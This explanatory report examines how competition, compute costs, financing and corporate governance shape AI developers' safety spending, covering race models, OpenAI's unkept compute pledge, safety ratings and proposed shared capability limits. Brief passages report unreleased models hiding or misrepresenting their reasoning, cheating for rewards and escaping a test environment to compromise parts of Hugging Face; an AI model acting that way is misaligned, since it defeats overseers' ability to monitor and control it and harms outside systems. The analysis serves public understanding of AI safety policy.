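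People who work at companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat firms as caring only about money because that is close to the worst case, but they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Staff have some power because AI researchers are scarce. When OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

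### Why competition can weaken these incentives

If being first is worth a lot, a company that cuts its safety work to move faster gives its competitors a reason to do the same. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they all took more care, but each gains by taking less.

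Being first may not be worth much, because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, as Chinese developers have done. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from very recent models, so a delay of a few months could be expensive.

Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they don't generally race to cut safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failures. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly where those pressures are weak.

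In early 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses. Anthropic clearly lost revenue by refusing, but this may have done little to reduce the risk.

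### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

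A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*. The extra danger only matters to the team's decision if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. In equilibrium, the gain from cutting corners equals the cost:

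s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

The other cases follow from the paper's formulas. This table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1:

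| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were 1 or more ahead, it could choose complete safety without falling behind.

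Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, mainly weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. When teams know nothing about capability and µ is 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two.

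These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single race with one winner, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. The model also leaves out customers and courts, and assumes that safety always slows a team down. It is mainly relevant to AI developers because a new competitor, though useful to customers, might leave every developer with less time for safety.

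### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of compute. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The results are:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. The constants A and B describe how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The size of the safety tax depends on θ. Better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe if θ is high, but makes it safer if θ is negative.

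A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance of all developers. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the chance that none does. Each developer chooses its spending to maximise:

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (total compute it buys)

The prize for winning is 1, *d* is the developer's loss from a disaster, and *r* is the price of compute. When compute is more expensive, identical developers buy less of it, both for safety research and for making their systems more capable. This raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, because the benefit of having weaker systems that are easier to control then outweighs the loss of safety research.

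For a simple example, take two developers that each start with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and let α and β both be 0.5. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 19%. Now suppose dearer compute leads both to halve their spending on performance and on safety:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each developer's odds of safety | falls 16% | rises 19% |
| Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | 11.7% | 8.5% |
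| Chance that at least one does | 22% | 16% |

In the full model the developers would also change how they divide their compute, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Some evidence suggests that it is above zero, but not whether it is above the threshold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes researchers' concern that reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating to get rewards. Jensen and colleagues also mention an experiment in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, but it concerned chatbots' answers, which may be a poor guide to preventing a disaster. So it is unclear whether the 2026 rise in GPU rental prices made AI more or less safe.

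### When subsidising one developer helps

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, subsidising one developer's compute makes everyone safer if the subsidy is very large and the developers would lose something in a disaster. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer no longer needs to rush and can use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller subsidy can make everyone less safe, because it increases performance without ending the race.

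If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, which developer to subsidise depends on the safety tax. When the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because if the stronger one is subsidised, the weaker one falls further behind and cuts corners on safety. When the tax is high, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, since this relieves some of the pressure on it. In the researchers' example of a very high tax, the best policy is to subsidise no one.

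Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer is reliably right only if the developers differ greatly in how hard they think safety is and the winner alone can cause a disaster. If the difference is small, helping the more careful developer can reduce safety, because its rival takes more risks to keep up. If the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one that fears it less. That developer then has less reason to rush, and its more careful rival won't give up as much safety to compete.

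The researchers solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held, but they didn't prove the results mathematically. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the market, and they benefit from better performance only through a higher chance of winning. In reality, a developer with no serious rivals might still hurry, because a better AI would earn more money.

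Supplier financing resembles a subsidy. In the model, a large subsidy is safe when one developer has an overwhelming advantage. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have between them supported both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither developer has such an advantage. If a supplier did give one developer that advantage, customers would have to rely on that developer.

### How newer models change these results

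*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This is consistent with the main result of Armstrong and colleagues about the number of teams. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh whose result about information differs from Armstrong's. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams make a single choice, whereas firms in a long race need to know whether the other has slowed down too.

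*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the firms are equally advanced, both pause when their AI is only somewhat beyond a safety threshold but race when it is far beyond it, possibly because a long pause would delay their profits too much. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both race forever. Slowing down is easier to sustain if the firms count some of society's losses as their own.

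Spending can replace some of the need for delay. An extension of the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this formula for how safety improves with time:

1 − e^(−λ × time)

Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and λ is the speed at which a developer learns to make its AI safe. At a λ of 0.5 a year, the result reaches 63% after two years. Doubling λ cuts that to one year, but the paper assumes diminishing returns, so it takes more than twice the spending. The main version of the model leaves out this spending choice and gives both competitors the same fixed λ.

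Companies that build products on a developer's AI can also invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer and its business customers, who each choose how much to spend on safety and bargain over the price of access. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds a legal minimum for safety and argues that a weak minimum can make matters worse. This could happen if, for example, a developer leaves its customers to take precautions that it would otherwise have taken itself.

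### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI made the clearest public promise of safety spending by a frontier developer. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on interviews with about six people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far below that share. Its leaders could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned them down. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. One of those leaders, Jan Leike,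 wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike's public account supports theirs. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman with the support of Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, but another said it had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, internal politics may explain part of the shortage, along with commercial pressure.

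The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment, which it interpreted as covering safety work beyond the Superalignment team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, but it dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, a much narrower goal than safety in general.

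OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so even if it had kept the promise in full, that amount would soon have become a small part of its total compute. If OpenAI had already secured as much by mid-2023 as it actually had at the end of 2024, about 384,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth would be about 77,000, or 4% of what it had at the end of 2025. For safety compute to keep pace with total compute, a developer growing this fast would have to promise a share of its future compute.

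### What developers disclose about safety spending

No developer publishes a safety budget that outsiders can compare with another's. The amounts could be large, since each 1% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 cost roughly $65 million. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. That duty doesn't require it to spend a specific amount on safety.

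A published total for safety spending would mean little without a definition of what it includes. A developer could count only research on catastrophic risks, or add the training that makes a chatbot polite and the filters that check every request. Filters are part of the cost of serving customers, so spending on them would grow with sales even if spending on safety research didn't.

The available evidence on staff is mostly about people leaving. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By August its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment had also left. These departures don't reveal how many people still work on safety, since the company may have replaced them or moved the work elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence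 of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI. Current head counts or compute figures for safety aren't available for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers either:

| Developer | Best available evidence on safety staff or compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 25 people on one team before it closed in 2024; no current total |
| SpaceXAI | no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Alibaba | safety work by its model team and a separate security team; no numbers |
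| Z.ai | some safety research built into products; no numbers |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek | no published total |

Published research is one possible substitute for spending figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, then had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The results reflect what companies choose to publish, which may be very different from what they spend money on. A short post can describe a huge experiment, and a developer has good reason to publish its safety research while keeping its best training methods secret. DeepMind also shouldn't be compared directly with the other two, according to the study, because its list contains papers rather than blog posts.

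### What safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the results, and protect whistleblowers. A panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The best possible score is 4.3. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

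| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
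| Mistral | not rated | F (0.33) | F |

Existential safety covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Customers have less reason to pay for it than for any other area, and companies score lowest on it, which fits the argument that firms underinvest in protecting outsiders. But these problems are also harder to solve, so companies might get low grades even if they spent a lot on them.

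None of the indicators measures a safety budget. Companies earn credit on many of them for publishing information, so a secretive developer could score badly despite doing careful work. They earn credit on one indicator for answering the Institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Reviewers also choose their own weights, so small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points.

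Testing the models themselves is a more direct approach. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Google has far more money than Anthropic, so this is some evidence that a developer's wealth is a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards. The test covers only deliberate misuse, not whether a model would behave dangerously on its own.

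Spending more on safety doesn't necessarily reduce risk more. A cheap filter might prevent a serious attack and so reduce risk more than an expensive research programme that produces nothing useful. Some of the Institute's reviewers doubted the industry's main research methods because noticing that a model is dangerous doesn't stop it from causing harm.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share-sale filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety, and that Anthropic will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too.

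The theory of a race to the bottom predicts that companies will keep building, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world might be no safer. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. It is very hard for outsiders to tell which motive matters more, because both lead to the same decision.

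### Models that developers have held back

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety rules. It then paused some other model work. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

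By the start of September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. So the delay was a real investment in safety, but it may have been fairly short. OpenAI was also rewriting the rules that had triggered the delay. Most of them dated from 2023, so an update was reasonable, but a company isn't firmly bound by a threshold it can change itself.

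A developer may keep a model private for reasons other than safety. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily for coding and generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

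In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some researchers said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees disagreed about whether this could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

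In their replies, the companies did not say how much they would slow down. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could make releases less frequent. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security. Neither company announced permanently cancelling a release.

Holding back a model also costs a developer less than the lost sales, because the developer can still use it. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and such models can also write code and help to develop their successors. Some people at the companies suggest selling products that rely on a private model without giving customers full access to it. But keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic told Mills. During testing in July, unreleased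 OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

### How a compute deal could affect safety

No study isolates the effect of a compute deal on safety. Developers sign these deals while also training new models and responding to new rules, and none publishes how much compute its safety researchers had before and after a deal. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, has a higher safety rating than Google and Meta, which own far more chips, but with so few companies to compare, many other differences could explain the higher rating.

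A compute deal that relieves a chip shortage could help safety researchers. When a developer has more customers than it can serve, every chip used for safety tests costs it sales. If it later has spare capacity under a take-or-pay contract, running those tests costs almost nothing extra, because it has to pay for the chips anyway.

Fixed bills increase the pressure to release models on time. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 average $5.8 billion a month, which it owes whether or not it has a new model to sell. A long delay could also make it miss the revenue targets that part of Google's promised investment depends on.

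For now, Anthropic could afford to delay releasing a model. If a three-month delay reduced its revenue by 10%, it would lose about $1.7 billion, based on its third-quarter sales. That is little more than 1% of the cash, investments and credit it had at the end of September. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a competitor and didn't come back.

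## What it means to rely on one developer's commercial incentives

Anthropic could afford to delay a model for safety reasons, but it would mostly be free not to. People who expect it to put safety first are relying on its incentives, and so are businesses that expect Claude to stay affordable. How much this reliance matters depends on who relies on the developer, what they need from it, and how quickly they could switch.

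Relying on one developer is most dangerous when switching to another model takes longer than the notice the developer gives before retiring the current one. SpaceXAI gave users of Grok 4.1 Fast about two weeks' notice that it was retiring the model. A customer that needed eight weeks to adapt and test a replacement would have had no working product for about six weeks.

Reliance is different from market dominance. SpaceXAI didn't dominate the market, but it was the only company selling that model. A developer could also have most of the market and still be easy to leave if customers could do the same work with an open-weight model.

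People rely on a company's goodwill, rather than its commercial incentives, when they expect it to keep doing something that loses money. While the activity is profitable, it is hard to tell which motive is behind it. A developer that tests its models carefully may care about the public, or it may only want to reassure the banks that buy from it. Outsiders learn which by seeing whether it keeps testing carefully once that costs more than it brings in.

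### Three cases of reliance

Suppose a small company sells a legal research tool that runs on Claude. It relies on Anthropic for access, a reasonable price, and a model that doesn't change in ways that break the tool. Connecting the tool to another model may take only a few lines of code, but the company would also have to rewrite its instructions to the model and check thousands of answers. If that costs $200,000 and Anthropic raises the company's bill by $10,000 a month, switching takes 20 months to pay for itself, so the company may well stay. If the increase is $50,000 a month, it takes four months. The cost of switching gives Anthropic some, but not unlimited, power over the price.

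Spellbook, the legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, which is some evidence that customers can escape this kind of reliance. Switching is harder for a company whose product works only with the newest model, because other developers might not sell an equivalent for several months.

A cloud provider can also rely on a developer. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion of the $4.2 billion a month that SpaceX receives from its three compute customers. If Anthropic left and SpaceX could rent out those chips only at half the price, SpaceX would lose about $1.6 billion a month. If chips were scarce, it could probably find new tenants within weeks. But Anthropic is most likely to leave, or fail to pay, when demand for AI is falling and other developers are cutting back too. A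 long contract helps the provider if the tenant no longer wants the chips, but not if the tenant runs out of money.

Members of the public who count on one developer to fund safety research have much less protection than its paying customers have. They have no contract and pay nothing, so they can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. They also may not learn that the work has shrunk. OpenAI's Superalignment team spent months short of the computing power the company had publicly promised, and outsiders found out only when the team's leaders resigned and staff spoke to a reporter.

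The public can get general safety research from several developers, universities and non-profits. Their published results remain available if one of them stops, though replacing a large team would take years. But the public relies on each developer, however small, for information about dangerous behaviour in its unreleased models, because only the developer can test them unless it gives outsiders access.

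### The argument for competing at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor partly because they wanted more influence over how safely AI develops. The argument for doing this is that commercial success serves safety, because influencing safety requires frontier models, which require a great deal of compute, and paying for that compute requires revenue and investors.

One objection is that people can do a lot of useful safety research without building frontier models. FAR.AI, for example, tested the safeguards of four models from outside the companies, and anyone can study open-weight models that are only six or seven months behind in some areas. Developers reply that the newest models behave in new ways. The employees who described models hiding their reasoning were talking about systems that outsiders can't examine. This is a good reason for researchers to have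 access to frontier models, but they can have that access without owning a company that builds them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

Building frontier models also gives a company bargaining power that it wouldn't get from access to another developer's models. If developers negotiate a limit on how capable AI may become, only a company able to exceed that limit has a concession to offer.

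A company also may not need to spend as much as the leaders, since followers have come close to matching them for far less money. But a follower that copies a leader's public model sees its dangers only after the leader has released it. The gap may also widen if AI begins to do most of the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. That reading supports spending heavily, but it is in tension with the company's mission. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

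A government, a donor or a profitable parent company could fund frontier AI instead of customers and investors. Developers can point to OpenAI as evidence that donations aren't enough. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it couldn't raise enough for compute. No government has since offered a safety-focused developer anything like the billions that Anthropic spends, and a parent company has commercial goals of its own. So a safety-focused developer does need money from customers and investors for now, but only because governments have chosen to spend their money on other things.

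The most serious objection is that revenue changes the company that earns it. The company hires people to sell products, pays its staff in shares, and signs contracts that it can honour only if sales keep growing. These obligations can affect hundreds of small decisions even if no one abandons the mission. The leading developers have retreated from their promises to pause, as we would expect if this objection is right. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor can also make the others less careful.

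Developers reply that if they abstain, others will build the technology instead. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. Anthropic can also point to its refusal to give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude. In August 2026, a federal court ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue on principle, but weaker evidence of what it would do if most of its revenue were at stake, because defence was a modest part of its business.

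The argument that another company would replace one that abstained justifies staying in the race only if the company is more careful than its replacement would be, and if its presence doesn't speed up its competitors. The argument can also be used to excuse almost any compromise, because a single compromise always looks small compared with leaving altogether. It would be more convincing from a company that said in advance what would make it stop.

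Even if every premise is true, it follows only that a company needs enough money to stay at the frontier, not that each additional dollar makes AI safer.

### Who decides when profit and safety conflict

Companies can give safety some protection by deciding who elects the board, who can remove it, and who can sue it. The main arrangements are as follows:

| Body | What it can compel | How far events have tested it |
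|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Directors must balance public and shareholder interests | No known lawsuit |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | It can elect and remove most of the board | It has appointed directors, but there is no known clash with management |
| Anthropic's founders | They have 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters | In force only since November 2026 |
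| OpenAI Foundation | It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | Its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but reinstated him within days; no known halt |
| Alphabet, parent of Google DeepMind | It controls DeepMind's budget, staff and releases | DeepMind tried for years to gain more independence and failed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, at Meta | He has a majority of shareholder votes | He has repeatedly outvoted other shareholders |

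Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does little to make them do so. Anthropic says the status doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to consider the public benefit. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI (now SpaceXAI) had done by 2024.

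Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought public benefit status wasn't enough. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's five trustees were to choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, but that right doesn't let it block them. Trustees who disliked a planned release would have to work through the directors they had chosen or replace those directors.

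Anthropic's share sale gave its founders control over most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of shares but sold only one to the public. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that gives them a majority of votes, including in elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Investors who wanted faster profits therefore couldn't outvote them. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the same arrangement concentrates authority over Claude in a very small group.

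Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of share, which Anthropic says can vote only on limited matters. If the trust and the founders seriously disagree, the outcome could therefore depend on people whose wealth is tied to the share price, although many of them joined because they care about safety.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The appointment of its newest member, Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, fits that view. A trustee with his background may be well placed to notice financial pressure on the company, but would need advice on whether a model is safe.

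OpenAI's structure gives a non-profit more direct power. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. The foundation then held about 26% of the shares, so it also gains when the company does well. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. However, the two boards began with largely the same members, so they are less likely to oppose each other.

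The most informative test of any of these structures came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had said he was not consistently candid with them, so this was not simply a dispute between safety and profit. Still, it showed that a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive can't make staff stay or investors keep paying, a weakness that Anthropic's trust may share.

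Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no comparable independent body. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its votes, and Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. Either company could fund expensive safety work for years, or cut it, without other shareholders' consent. Advertising profits relieve some of the pressure to sell AI quickly, but the public then relies on the judgement of one or two people.

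### Ways to reduce reliance

A customer can rely less on one developer by using several models. If two services each failed as often as Anthropic's did in spring 2026, but for unrelated reasons, both would be down at the same time for only about 43 minutes a year. The actual overlap would be longer, because customers who lose one service rush to the other, and both may depend on the same cloud provider. The customer also has to test every change on both models, and may lose the discount for committing all its spending to one developer. Using several models doesn't help people who rely on a developer's safety work.

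Open weights protect customers better against a price rise or the retirement of a model, since a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it. But the company has to rent or buy chips, accept a model some months behind the best, and depend on the developer for the next version. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, and Chinese start-ups may also stop publishing theirs if they can't make money from models that others resell. Open weights help safety researchers, but they also let criminals remove the safeguards, and no one can recall a dangerous model once its weights are out.

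Governments can pay for computing power that researchers use without a developer's permission. The British government's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Together they provide about 0.5% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. That is enough for useful research on open-weight models, but far too little to train a frontier model. Giving researchers 5% as much compute as Anthropic used for R&D in the first half of 2026 would cost about $650 million a year. Public funding also depends on politics, and chips alone don't give researchers access to a developer's private models.

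Legal duties can make a developer do safety work even when it is unprofitable. In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary White House accord that includes independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

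OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and says meeting certain safety standards should take priority over faster progress. Binding rules also have drawbacks. Audits are a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google, so they could leave customers with fewer alternatives. A government can misuse its power over a company, as the court found in Anthropic's case. And it is harder for a law to require good research than to require model testing.

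### Limits agreed between developers

Developers could instead agree not to build AI beyond a certain level until they can control it. That would ease the fear that a careful company will fall behind. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

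On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that fully shares its developer's goals, if it were far beyond their understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

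OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text after its main training and before reinforcement learning. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on private code that the company keeps out of training. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

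Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggested that developers stop at a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim, who quotes this plan in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), objects that losses from different companies' models aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second.

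Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the training it replaced. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan used. The difference came from later training, which a limit on loss wouldn't restrict.

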